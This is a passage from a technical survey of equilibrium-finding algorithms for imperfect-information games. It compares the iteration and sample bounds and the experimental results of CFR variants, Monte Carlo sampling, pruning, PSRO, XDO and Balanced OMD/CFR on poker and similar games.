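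For poker, Zinkevich and colleagues went further in the long version of their 2007 paper and derived a bound that depends on the number of betting situations and not on the number of cards. The probability of each hand is fixed, and these probabilities add up to one, so the regrets for the different hands in the same betting situation add up to no more than the regret for a single hand that a player always holds. The table shows the three bounds for Kuhn poker, where Δ = 4, for an exploitability of 0.01.

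| Bound on regret | Iterations, 3 cards | Iterations, 52 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of information sets | 46 million | 13.8 billion |
| M-values | 11 million | 194 million |
| Betting situations only | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |

How much the M-values help depends on the game. Among the games that Lanctot and colleagues tested, the M-values reduce the number of iterations by a factor of about 340 in seven-card Goofspiel, 39 in a tic-tac-toe variant with delayed information, and only 2.6 in a pursuit game called Princess and Monster.

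Actual runs finish far sooner than any of these bounds suggest. Zinkevich and colleagues' largest poker game had 57.3 million information sets. The first bound would require more than 10²⁴ iterations to reach the accuracy their program reached in two billion, and each of their iterations sampled only a tiny part of the tree.

Other regret minimisers have better guarantees. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret against the best fixed strategy after T rounds is on the order of √(HAT), up to logarithms, where H is the largest number of decisions the player makes in one play and A is the player's total number of actions across all information sets. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of rounds needed for an average regret of ε falls from |Sᵢ|²|A|/ε² to HA/ε². In six-sided Liar's Dice, player 1 has 12,288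 information sets with up to 12 actions each, 24,570 actions in all, and at most seven decisions per play, so the factor in front of 1/ε² drops from 1.8 billion to about 172,000. The theorem assumes that the opponent's moves are fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover two learners who keep adapting to each other.

Some gradient-based methods, such as the excessive gap technique, need on the order of 1/ε iterations instead of 1/ε² (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning*).

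### Monte Carlo CFR

Each pass of CFR visits many histories that change the strategy very little. Monte Carlo CFR, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, samples part of the tree in each iteration and divides the payoffs by the probability of having sampled them. The regrets are then correct on average. They analysed two ways to sample:

- *Outcome sampling* draws a single play from start to end and updates only the information sets along it.
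- *External sampling* draws one action for chance and for the opponent wherever they move, but tries every action of the player whose strategy it is updating.

The game from the previous section has ten actions at each of six alternating turns, so a full pass reads a million leaves. External sampling reads 1,000 (10³) for each player, and outcome sampling reads one. In general, external sampling visits about √|H| nodes per iteration if the players make roughly equal numbers of decisions.

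With probability 1 − p, the regret of external sampling is at most 1 + √(2/p) times the M-value bound. At 95% confidence the multiplier is 7.3, so the bound on iterations grows by a factor of about 54, regardless of the size of the game. In a large tree, the work per iteration falls by a much larger factor.

The bound for outcome sampling has a further factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability with which the program samples any final history that chance and the opponent can reach. The number of iterations the bound requires therefore grows with 1/δ². Lanctot and colleagues chose a random action 60% of the time and followed the current strategy otherwise. In Kuhn poker, each of the two actions then has a probability of at least 0.3. A play with three decisions can have a probability as low as 1/6 × 0.3³ = 0.0045, which makes 1/δ² about 49,000.

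No choice of sampling probabilities avoids the problem. The probabilities of all final histories add up to one, so the smallest, δ, can't exceed one divided by their number. Leduc poker has 5,520 final histories, so 1/δ² is at least 30 million. Outcome sampling can reduce the nodes visited per iteration by a factor of at most 9,457, the number of nodes in the tree, so its guarantee is worse than the full pass's.

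Tang and colleagues count only the depth of the tree as the work in each iteration of Monte Carlo CFR, and conclude that it can reduce the total computation by a factor of up to |S|. Their estimate combines the short iterations of outcome sampling with the δ = 1 of external sampling, but neither method has both.

In experiments, outcome sampling does much better than its guarantee. Plain CFR visited 2.5 billion nodes to bring exploitability in Goofspiel below 0.5, while external sampling needed a few million and outcome sampling did better still. Outcome sampling was worse than plain CFR in the tic-tac-toe variant, the only game where external sampling did not beat CFR by a wide margin. A full pass over Goofspiel took 110 seconds, compared with 150 milliseconds for an iteration of external sampling and 150 microseconds for one of outcome sampling.

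Zinkevich and colleagues had already sampled the cards in their poker runs, so each iteration visited 18,496 of the 1.65 × 10¹² states in their largest game. The two billion iterations visited about as many states in total as 22 full passes through the game would. The resulting strategy lost 0.0022 small bets per hand to a best response within the simplified game.

Outcome sampling can also learn from actual play, since it doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. Pasteris and colleagues note that the Monte Carlo bounds don't limit the regret of the plays themselves, because the program plays a more exploratory strategy than the one whose regret it measures.

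### Pruning: starting with every action and dropping the bad ones

CFR can skip any part of the tree that the opponent never plays towards, because that part adds nothing to the player's regrets. This is called partial pruning. Such parts are common because regret matching gives probability zero to every action with a negative total regret. In the tic-tac-toe variant, the first iteration visited 142 million nodes and later ones as few as 5 million.

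The program can also temporarily skip parts of the tree that a player's own strategy avoids. *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) introduced this method. Suppose an action's total regret is −1,000 and payoffs vary by at most 1. The action can't return to play for 1,000 iterations, so the program ignores everything after it for that long. It then computes one best response, in that part of the tree only, to the opponent's average strategy over the skipped iterations, and updates the regrets as if the player had used that response throughout. This replaces a thousand traversals of that part with one. If each player avoids 90% of the nodes, partial pruning still visits 10% of the tree, while regret-based pruning visits about 1%.

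Compared with partial pruning alone, the method made CFR more than 8 times faster in Leduc poker and 12 times faster in a version with five bet sizes. It made CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, about 2 times faster in the first game and 10 times faster in the second.

Best-response pruning, from Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper, skips an action if even the best possible play after it, against the opponent's average strategy so far, would earn less than the player has actually earned. After t iterations, the average can change by only about 1/t per iteration. The program can therefore safely skip an action that trails by a tenth of the payoff range for about t/10 more iterations. If the action keeps trailing by that much, each skip is a tenth longer than the last, and the program checks the action about 73 times between iteration 1,000 and iteration 1,000,000.

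Actions that are not best responses to any equilibrium strategy of the opponent eventually drop out in this way. Let H* be the set of histories that remain when players use only best responses to equilibrium strategies. Then T iterations visit on the order of |H*|T + |H| ln T nodes, instead of |H|T. (Brown and Sandholm call this set S, but in this report S stands for the information sets.) The program can also free the memory used for dropped branches, which reduced memory by a factor of 7 in Brown and Sandholm's experiments. Memory matters because the data for solving limit hold'em took 262 tebibytes before compression.

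Pruning and double oracle are both meant to limit work to the part of the tree that matters. Double oracle starts with few actions and searches the full tree for more, while pruning starts with all of them and at first needs memory for the whole game. Brown and Sandholm suggest avoiding this memory requirement by solving a smaller, simplified game first. Pruning reduces the computation in each iteration but doesn't change the bound on the number of iterations, which includes the factor |S|².

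Best-response pruning and double oracle also keep different actions. In Kuhn poker, if player 1 holds a jack or a king, betting earns as much as checking against player 2's only equilibrium strategy. Best-response pruning can never permanently drop those two bets, so it keeps 9 of player 1's 12 actions. Double oracle could finish without them, because player 1 has an equilibrium strategy that uses only 7.

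### A local best response at each information set

Brown and Sandholm also discuss CFR-BR, in which one player runs CFR and the other plays a full best response in every iteration. The best responder never has positive regret, but the CFR player faces the worst possible opponent every time and accumulates more regret. In experiments, CFR-BR converges more slowly than CFR.

Ju, Hei and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Nash Equilibrium Convergence in Monte Carlo Settings*, make a change that takes less computation because it needs no separate walk of the tree. Their counterfactual-value fictitious play adds up the counterfactual values of each action and always plays the action with the highest total. In the queen example, the totals after two iterations would be −5/12 for folding and −1/2 for calling, so player 1 would always fold, whereas regret matching folds three times in four. The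 chosen action is a best response only at that information set, since the values still assume the player's current strategy later in the game.

The updates are simpler than regret matching's, and every strategy is pure, so partial pruning skips more of the tree. Ju and colleagues combined the rule with Monte Carlo sampling and found it 20% to 50% faster than sampled CFR. On a two-player hold'em subgame with about 89,000 information sets, exploitability after two hours was 0.289 big blinds per hundred hands, compared with 0.358 for sampled CFR. In small games such as Kuhn poker, CFR variants that traverse the full tree could still be faster.

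The convergence proof is doubtful because it requires the rule to keep regret low against any sequence of opponents, and always choosing the action with the highest total payoff does not. Suppose two actions pay 1/2 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and so on in alternation. The action with the higher total always pays 0 in the next round, so the player earns at most 1/2 over T rounds, while always playing either action would earn about T/2. Fictitious play does converge in two-player zero-sum matrix games, but that alone doesn't give the guarantee that CFR needs at every information set of a tree. The support for the method is therefore experimental.

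### The fastest variants in 2025 and 2026

Most of the fast variants change how CFR adds up regrets. Xu and colleagues set out the rules side by side:

- CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, so an action that starts to do well returns to play at once. It also gives later iterations more weight in the average and updates the players in turn, so that the second responds to the first's new strategy.
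- Discounted CFR (DCFR) shrinks the regrets from earlier iterations.
- Predictive CFR+ (PCFR+) assumes that the next regrets will equal the latest ones and includes them before choosing a strategy.

A program built on CFR+ essentially solved limit hold'em. CFR+ has no better worst-case bound than CFR, but in practice its error tends to fall in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) presents a variant that beat CFR+ in every game tested.

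By 2026, researchers were treating DCFR and PCFR+ as the state of the art, for example in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), but no variant performs best in every game. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) compares update rules after 10,000 iterations on three games. The table shows exploitability relative to the version that updates the players in turn, and lower is better.

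| Update rule | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in turn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both players at once | 119 | 321 | 8 |
| Predictive regret matching | 0.07 | 32 | 3.8 |

Prediction was 14 times better in Kuhn poker and 32 times worse in Leduc poker. Updating the players in turn did better than updating them simultaneously in all three games. Updating in turn takes about twice the work per iteration, but that probably doesn't cancel differences this large. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, to search for better rules for adding up regrets and turning them into strategies.

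The ranking changes again in very large games, because a full pass is impossible and sampling makes the regrets too noisy for most of these rules. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2018 that one of their discounted variants works with sampling, while Ju and colleagues found that CFR+ and PCFR+ are not suited to it. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, sampled methods overtook the full-traversal variants as the games grew.

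Faster hardware has shortened a full pass without changing the number of nodes. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote CFR as matrix operations and ran it on a GPU up to 10,000 times faster than the widely used library OpenSpiel ran on a CPU. OpenSpiel is a slow baseline, though, because its programmers wrote it for readability. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, found that Kim and Sandholm's program was still slower than a well-optimised CPU program. Their solver lays out the whole tree in fixed arrays, records one iteration and replays it. It ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's on the same GPU, and finished an iteration of CFR+ on a no-limit hold'em subgame in 0.4 milliseconds.

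Much of that speed depends on the game staying the same between iterations. A double oracle program would have to lay out and record its restricted game again each time it added an action, so counts of nodes visited may understate its running time on a GPU.

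## 2017 to 2021: adding whole strategies or adding actions

The solvers described so far store a number for every action at every information set they work on. Video games and robot contests have too many situations for that, and some have a continuous range of actions. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted double oracle to such games. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), finds best responses by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays the game many times and is adjusted to favour the choices that led to higher rewards.

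1. Each player starts with one stored strategy, such as random play.
2. The program plays every stored strategy of one player against every stored strategy of the other, many times over, and writes the average payoffs into a matrix.
3. It solves the matrix game, which gives each player a mix of stored strategies.
4. For each player, it trains a new network. The opponent draws one stored strategy from the mix at the start of each play and follows it to the end.
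5. It stores the new networks and goes back to step 2 to fill in the missing entries.

If step 3 uses a Nash equilibrium and step 4 uses exact best responses, this is the double oracle algorithm of 2003. Other rules in step 3 give other methods, such as fictitious play, which weights all stored strategies equally.

Each round requires solving a complete learning problem for each player, and a new network may have to relearn basic skills that earlier networks already had. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, which trains a fixed number of networks at once against slightly outdated copies of each other. This takes less time but doesn't reduce the total amount of training.

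Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains one network to respond to the opponent's average past play and another to imitate the player's own past responses. In Leduc poker, PSRO improved faster than NFSP at first, but NFSP ended at a lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues suspected that this was because PSRO mixes complete strategies at the start of the game, whereas NFSP can adjust its average strategy deep in the tree.

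### Nine strategies where three would do

If the best responses and the matrix solutions are exact, every round except the last adds a new pure strategy for at least one player. The number of rounds therefore can't exceed the two players' total number of pure strategies. A player with |Sᵢ| information sets has at most |A| to the power |Sᵢ| of them. Summed over both players, this bound is 128 in Kuhn poker and more than 10¹⁴⁰ in Leduc poker. McAleer and colleagues knew of no better general guarantee, and they built a small game in which PSRO adds every pure strategy.

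In this game, player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables, both players learn the choice, and they then play one round at that table. Player 2's strategy consists of a move for each table, so player 2 has 3² = 9 strategies. Player 1's strategy consists of a table and a move, so player 1 has 6. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO 150 times with exact best responses and random starting strategies. It added all 9 of player 2's strategies in 122 runs and all 6 of player 1's in every run.

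An equilibrium needs only three strategies per player. Player 2 can play the same move at both tables, choosing rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each. Player 2's move is then uniformly random whichever table player 1 chooses. PSRO did not find this small set because a best response picks whatever is best at each table against the current mix, so PSRO accumulated combinations such as "rock at the first table, scissors at the second". With k tables there are 3ᵏ combinations.

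### Mixing at every information set

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO), which McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores the same kind of strategies as PSRO but builds a different restricted game from them. At each information set, a player may take any action that at least one of their stored strategies takes there. Suppose player 2 has stored "rock at the first table, paper at the second" and "paper at the first, rock at the second". In PSRO, player 2 can only choose how often to use each strategy, so if they play rock 70% of the time at the first table, they must play it 30% of the time at the second. In XDO, player 2 can play either action at each table, so they can choose the two probabilities independently.

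In each round, XDO solves the restricted game to accuracy ε, usually with CFR+. Where the solution doesn't prescribe an action, XDO fills one in arbitrarily. It then computes a best response for each player in the full game and stores both. It stops when neither best response gains more than ε. If the best responses are only accurate to within δ, no strategy in the full game can gain more than ε + δ, so the result is an (ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium.

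XDO does not need the temporary values that Bošanský and colleagues' sequence-based algorithm uses, because its stored strategies specify an action at every information set. XDO's restricted game grows faster, so the algorithm needs fewer rounds but does more work in each. Some of the added actions come from parts of a strategy that play never reached.

### The bound on rounds

If XDO does not stop after a round, one player's best response earns more than ε above the restricted solution. That solution is an ε-equilibrium of the restricted game, so no strategy that uses only the allowed actions can earn that much. The best response must therefore use at least one new action, which XDO adds to the restricted game. XDO never removes actions, so it can continue at most as many times as there are actions to add.

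McAleer and colleagues bound the number of rounds by the number of information sets of both players, because each new action leads the player to at least one information set that the restricted game did not contain before. The count has to include final information sets, which describe what a player knows when the game ends, because a player's last action leads only to these. The symbol |S| in the cost formulas usually covers only the information sets where someone has to act, and the bound is false with that meaning.

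A matching game shows the difference. Two players each pick one of n actions at the same time. Player 1 wins n − 1 if the actions match and loses 1 if they differ. Each player acts at one information set, so |S| = 2. Both players start with action 1 only, and ties always go to the lowest-numbered action. Player 2's best response is action 2, which player 1 cannot yet match, so XDO adds it for player 2. Player 1 adds action 2 in the next round, then player 2 adds action 3, and so on. XDO adds one action per round and needs 2n − 1 rounds, or 19 for ten actions.

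Counting actions gives a bound that avoids the problem. If each player starts with one stored strategy, every information set already has one allowed action. XDO then takes at most 1 + Σ(|A(s)| − 1) rounds, where the sum runs over both players' information sets. The 1 counts the final round, which adds no actions. The bound is 13 rounds for Kuhn poker and 24,565 for six-sided Liar's Dice. The second number is almost equal to |S| because information sets in Liar's Dice have two actions on average. In games with many actions per information set, |S| can be far too low as a bound.

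### Many matching games at once

XDO can do much better than its general bound because one best response can add an action at many information sets. McAleer and colleagues show this with k copies of the matching game. Chance picks a copy, both players see which one, and they play it. A best response chooses an action in every copy, so all k copies gain actions in the same round, and XDO finishes in at most 2n rounds for any k. The general bound is 2k(n + 1) rounds, since each player has k information sets at which to act and kn final ones.

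2n rounds are also enough for PSRO if it breaks ties the same way in every copy, because each stored strategy then plays the same action in all of them. To show that PSRO can be slow, McAleer and colleagues therefore made the copies differ by changing the payoffs for matching.

Any fully mixed strategy of player 2 can be made the equilibrium strategy by choosing the payoffs. Such a strategy has k(n − 1) free probabilities, n − 1 for each copy, while a mix of m pure strategies has only m − 1 free weights. The mixes of any k(n − 1) pure strategies therefore fill a region with one dimension too few. There are finitely many such regions, so they can't fill the whole space of strategies, just as finitely many lines can't fill a square. Some equilibrium strategy therefore lies a positive distance from all of them. Since PSRO adds one strategy per player in each round, it needs at least k(n − 1)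 + 1 rounds to come close to this equilibrium. XDO still needs at most 2n rounds, because one player or the other keeps adding an action in every copy.

| 100 copies, 10 actions each | Rounds |
|---|---|
| XDO, in this game | at most 20 |
| XDO, general bound | at most 2,200 |
| PSRO, with suitably changed payoffs | at least 901 |
| PSRO, general bound | at most 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

The lower bound for PSRO grows only linearly with k, far below the general bound. Researchers later proved that plain double oracle can need exponentially many rounds. McAleer and colleagues ran the modified games with 2 to 128 copies. XDO and CFR kept exploitability fairly low in the time available, while PSRO fell further behind as the number of copies grew.

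They also gave each action interchangeable copies, or clones, so that a matching game has mn actions in n classes of m. XDO then adds at most 2n actions per player in each game. Their proposition gives 2n as the total for all k games, but the bound can only hold per game, because an equilibrium must use all n classes in every game. With 50 clones per class, XDO adds at most 4% of the actions.

### What the experiments counted

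In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO after 150, and PSRO needed more than 20 times as many rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.1. Both methods used exact best responses. Part of the gap may be due to noise, because each entry in PSRO's matrix was an average over only 100 games, in which a player could win or lose up to 13 chips. If the payoff of a single game typically varies by two chips, each entry is off by about 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 exploitability threshold.

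Counting rounds also favours XDO, because each XDO round solves a game tree, while each PSRO round solves a small matrix. McAleer and colleagues therefore also compared XDO with CFR+ by the number of game states visited. They used Leduc poker, a version in which every action has two clones, and a small version of Oshi-Zumo, in which players bid coins to push a token towards the opponent's end of a board.

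| Game | Final restricted game, share of all states | XDO compared with CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 85% | about equal |
| Leduc poker with two clones | 43% | clearly better |
| Oshi-Zumo | about 50% | slightly better |

The cloned game has about 50 times as many states as ordinary Leduc poker, so a restricted game without superfluous clones would contain about 2% of the cloned game's states. XDO's contained 43%. One likely reason is that the opponent's strategy is arbitrary wherever the restricted solution doesn't define it. If the opponent can see which clone a player used, an unused clone leads to states where the opponent plays arbitrarily, and that alone may make the clone profitable for a best response. XDO's lead also shrank when it chose at random among equally good best responses.

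The counts left out the states visited by best responses. McAleer and colleagues excluded PSRO and fictitious play from the comparison because these methods visit the tree only to compute best responses. For XDO, the share of work left out depends on how many CFR+ passes it makes over each restricted game. The cloned game has roughly 470,000 states, so two exact best responses by plain traversal visit up to 940,000, about as many as five CFR+ passes over the final restricted game. The omitted states are therefore about 5% of the work in a round of 100 passes and almost half in a round of five.

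XDO's stopping rule probably makes the omission larger. XDO solves each restricted game until the solution's exploitability there is below both a target, which tightens each round, and the solution's exploitability in the full game. Each check of the second condition requires computing a best response for both players in the full game, so there can be many more of these traversals than rounds.

### The neural version

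Neural XDO (NXDO) extends the idea to games too large to list the allowed actions at every information set. The player chooses among the stored networks, and the chosen network picks the action. A PSRO player makes this choice once, before play begins, while an NXDO player makes it at every decision. With ten stored networks and five decisions in a play, a PSRO player has 10 options, while an NXDO player has 10⁵ ways to combine the networks. The number of options at each decision grows with every round, so the restricted game can eventually become harder to solve than the original. For games with a manageable number of actions, McAleer and colleagues also tested a variant that lists the original actions.

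NXDO trains its best responses by reinforcement learning and solves the restricted game with NFSP, which also learns from played games. In Leduc poker with 20 clones of each action, a best response took between 40,000 and 100,000 episodes. Training ended early if the average reward had risen by less than 0.01 over the last 20,000 episodes. For the first seven rounds, the program used an untrained network instead of solving the restricted game. After that, each restricted game took at least 200,000 episodes. The two best responses in a round together took 80,000 to 200,000, so the restricted game used at least half of each later round's episodes.

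The balance shifts further toward the restricted game in the Loss Game, in which two players adjust a list of numbers to raise or lower a mathematical function. NXDO skipped the restricted game for the first five rounds, then trained on it 1.5 times as long in each round as in the one before. The restricted game received 38 times as much training in the fifteenth round as in the sixth, while the limit on training a best response stayed the same.

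NXDO reached a lower exploitability than PSRO and NFSP in 20-clone Leduc poker for the same number of episodes, but its margin was smaller than in the experiments with exact best responses. McAleer and colleagues attribute the smaller margin to the experience NXDO needs to solve its restricted game with NFSP. PSRO solves its matrix without learning, but it has to play 3,000 games for each pair of strategies to fill the matrix in, and the comparison did not count these games. After 20 rounds the matrix has about 400 entries, which take 1.2 million games to fill in, compared with 1.6 to 4 million episodes to train the 40 best responses. NXDO's margin over PSRO would therefore probably have been larger if these games had been counted.

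NXDO also beat PSRO in the Loss Game, where the players adjust either 2 or 16 numbers at a time. It was less competitive in ordinary Kuhn and Leduc poker, because training almost every useful pure strategy takes little time compared with solving the restricted games.

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman later worked on a compromise in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025). Their method builds a simplified game tree from simulated plays, which keeps some of the game's order of moves without reproducing every information set. It converged faster when new strategies responded to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium even in parts of the tree that play doesn't reach.

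### What a learned best response costs

PSRO runs in 2026 still use thousands of episodes for every best response. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) used 10,000 for each player in Leduc poker, over 100 rounds. This figure is low partly because they estimated the game's probabilities and payoffs from the recorded plays and calculated a response to the estimates, instead of training neural networks. For continuous games, they trained networks with 50,000 episodes per response. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 200,000 in Leduc poker and 300,000 in Goofspiel.

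| Experiment | Episodes per best response | Two players, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bighashdel and colleagues, Leduc poker | 10,000 | 2 million |
| McAleer and colleagues, 20-clone Leduc poker | 40,000–100,000 | 8–20 million |
| Liu and colleagues, Leduc poker | 200,000 | 40 million |
| Liu and colleagues, Goofspiel | 300,000 | 60 million |

Liu and colleagues argue that filling in the payoff matrix takes longer than training. In their example, four players have ten strategies each and the program plays each combination 1,000 times. The latest round alone requires 3.4 million games, while training a best response takes about 10,000. The argument is weaker for two players. At the same rate, a matrix with 100 strategies per player takes 10 million games, which is five times the lowest training total in the table but only a quarter of the training in their own Leduc runs.

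Their alternative stores a limited number of strategies (30 worked well) and doesn't use the matrix games. It judges the strategies by the results of training games and drops a weak one whenever it adds a new one. PSRO took 2.6 times as long as this method in Leduc poker, 1.8 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel.

Bighashdel and colleagues halve the number of plays needed for training by using the same recordings for both players' responses. When both players followed only their current mixes, the recordings contained too few of the actions that a best response needs to try, and exploitability in Leduc poker stopped falling early. Having each player follow the response under training half the time brought the result close to PSRO's. Their theorem about this kind of exploration gives no assurance at that setting, because the error it permits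 is at least as large as the whole range of payoffs. They acknowledge that PSRO and their variants need substantially more samples than typical multi-agent learning methods.

Training more candidates in each round can reduce the number of rounds. For any version of PSRO that chooses its mix using only the payoffs between stored strategies, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a matrix game with N strategies on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N. A rule that knows the full game could finish the same kind of game in at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the size of the equilibrium's support. The paper's method trains several candidate responses in each round, estimates how exploitable the stored set would be with each one added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. The candidates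 share a single network to limit the extra training. In the paper's experiments, the method reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO variants with the same number of game interactions.

### Against other deep solvers

In the largest comparison of PSRO with other kinds of deep learning, PSRO was largely uncompetitive. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, trained seven algorithms in 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each, on five games with between 6 million and 27 million information sets. The games were a version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. The best performers were the three general policy-gradient methods, in which a network plays against itself and shifts probability towards actions that did better than expected.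 PSRO did sometimes find an equilibrium in one version of Hex.

Longer training of each best response did not help. Rudolph and colleagues first tried 125 to 8,000 episodes per response, then 2,500 to 160,000. The best tenth of settings had an exploitability of at most 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game, in the first range and 0.88 to 0.97 in the second, where 1 is the worst possible value. The fixed budget of steps explains at least part of this. A game of tic-tac-toe lasts at least five moves, so 160,000 games take at least 800,000 moves. If every move counts as a step, the budget allows about a dozen such responses, or six rounds.

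The comparison included the original PSRO but not its many variants or NXDO. Four of the five games are similar to each other, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would have continued to improve after 10 million steps. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against plain PSRO on a small budget of training steps, but weaker evidence about methods that recombine actions.

Programs do not yet have to learn their best responses in games of this size. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes an exact best response in 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor, so 100 would take less than 80 minutes even in the slowest game. However, an algorithm that uses exact best responses can still make slow progress. In one version of tic-tac-toe, fictitious play, which computes best responses in every iteration, still had an exploitability of 0.10 after 512 iterations, compared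 with 0.0004 for Discounted CFR.

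## From 2022: counting games played instead of nodes visited

The PSRO runs above use thousands of episodes for each best response, without guaranteeing how good the result is. Learning theorists have worked out how many episodes such a guarantee requires. In the learning model from the first section, two learners play the same unknown game T times. Each fixes its strategy before an episode and uses its own observations to choose its strategy for the next. If both keep their regret low, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, as in CFR.

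Let S₁ and S₂ be the players' numbers of information sets, A₁ and A₂ the most actions each player has at any information set, and H the most decisions a player makes in one episode. The bounds below omit constants and logarithms, as well as powers of H unless H appears in the bound.

The best bound before 2022 came from IXOMD, an algorithm introduced in *Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues, 2021), which finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in (S₁²A₁ + S₂²A₂)/ε² episodes. Bai and colleagues reduced this to (S₁A₁ + S₂A₂)/ε² and proved that no algorithm can do better in general. In six-sided Liar's Dice, their result lowers the factor multiplying 1/ε² from 3.6 billion to 295,000.

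### Balanced exploration on a lopsided tree

Suppose a learner first chooses left or right. After left, it always reaches the same second decision. After right, chance shows it one of nine cards with equal probability, and each card leads to a different second decision. Every second decision has two actions, after which the game ends. The learner has 11 information sets, ten of them in the second layer.

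If the learner tosses a coin at every decision, then in 1,000 episodes it reaches the one information set after left about 500 times and each of the nine after right about 56 times. If it goes left only one time in ten, it reaches each of the ten about 100 times.

Bai and colleagues define a balanced exploration strategy of this kind for each layer of the tree. Before layer h, the strategy plays each action in proportion to the number of layer-h information sets that can follow it. From layer h on, it plays all actions with equal probability. In deep trees, this can reach late decisions far more often than coin tossing does. For example, in a game with up to ten decisions in a row between stopping and going on, a player who tosses a coin each time reaches the tenth decision in one of 512 episodes on average, while the balanced strategy for the tenth layer always reaches it.

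The proofs rely on one property of these strategies. For any strategy of the learner, if you divide the weight of each sequence ending in layer h by the balanced strategy's weight for that sequence and add up the results, the sum is always the number of information sets in the layer times the number of actions. In the lopsided tree, the balanced weights are 1/20 for each sequence after left and 9/20 for each sequence after right. A strategy that always goes left uses one second-layer sequence, so its sum is 1 ÷ (1/20) = 20. A strategy that always goes right uses nine, so its sum is 9 ÷ (9/20) = 20. Dividing by the coin-tosser's weights, all 1/4, gives 4 and 36 instead. In the stopping game, the sum for a strategy that always goes on is 2 with the balanced weights and 1,024 with the coin-tosser's. A large sum means that the strategy depends on sequences rarely tried during exploration, which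 makes estimates of its payoff noisy.

### The mirror-descent version

Online mirror descent changes a strategy after every episode, moving it towards lower estimated losses without letting it jump far from where it was. In Balanced OMD, the version by Bai and colleagues, the learner plays its current strategy and uses the balanced weights only to set the size of each change:

1. The learner plays one episode.
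2. For each action it took, it divides the loss by the weight that its current strategy gives to the sequence ending in that action. A sequence that it plays a quarter of the time therefore counts fourfold when it comes up. Actions that it did not take get an estimated loss of zero.
3. It adds a small multiple of the balanced weight to each divisor. This keeps the estimate bounded when the current weight is close to zero, at the price of a slight bias.
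4. Working back from the last decision, it multiplies the probability of each action it took by e to the power of −η × (balanced weight) × (estimated loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At earlier decisions, the exponent also includes a correction for the changes further down.

Suppose that η = 1, the learner still chooses each action with probability 1/2, and an episode ends with a loss of 1. Every second-layer sequence has weight 1/4, so the estimated loss is 4, ignoring step 3. If the learner went left, the exponent is −4/20 and the probability of its second action falls from 50% to 45%. If it went right, the exponent is −36/20 and the probability falls from 50% to 14%. The step is larger on the right because each of the nine cards comes up in only a ninth of the episodes that go there. IXOMD, by contrast, uses the same step size everywhere.

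Over T episodes, player 1's regret is at most S₁A₁ log A₁/η + ηH³T, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Increasing η lowers the first term and raises the second, and their sum is smallest when both equal √(H³S₁A₁T log A₁). Dividing by T gives the average regret, which falls below ε after about H³S₁A₁/ε² episodes.

### The CFR version

Balanced CFR plays H episodes in each round, one for every layer. In the h-th episode, the learner follows the balanced strategy for layer h through that layer, then its current strategy. In the lopsided tree, the learner starts the first episode of a round by choosing left or right with equal probability, then uses its current strategy. In the second episode, it goes right with probability 0.9, then chooses between two actions with equal probability. The learner divides the losses by the balanced weights and updates its regrets at the information sets it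 reached.

The balanced weight of a sequence ending in layer h is at least 1/(XA), where X is the number of information sets in that layer and A is the number of actions. Dividing by this weight therefore multiplies a loss by at most 20 in the lopsided tree. Outcome sampling may divide by far smaller probabilities, which is why its guarantee is weak.

Balanced CFR needs H⁴(S₁A₁ + S₂A₂)/ε² episodes, H times as many as Balanced OMD, because it plays H episodes in each round. This bound is for the Hedge update, which multiplies probabilities by exponentials much as in step 4 above. Using regret matching instead multiplies player 1's term by A₁ and player 2's by A₂. As with Monte Carlo CFR, the regret guarantee doesn't apply to the episodes actually played.

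### A lower bound without an opponent

Bai and colleagues prove their lower bound with a game in which player 2 has only one action. Player 1 makes H decisions in a row, with A₁ actions each, and sees everything. Each ending pays 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. With ten decisions and two actions each, the game has 1,024 endings, and reaching one reveals nothing about the probabilities of the others.

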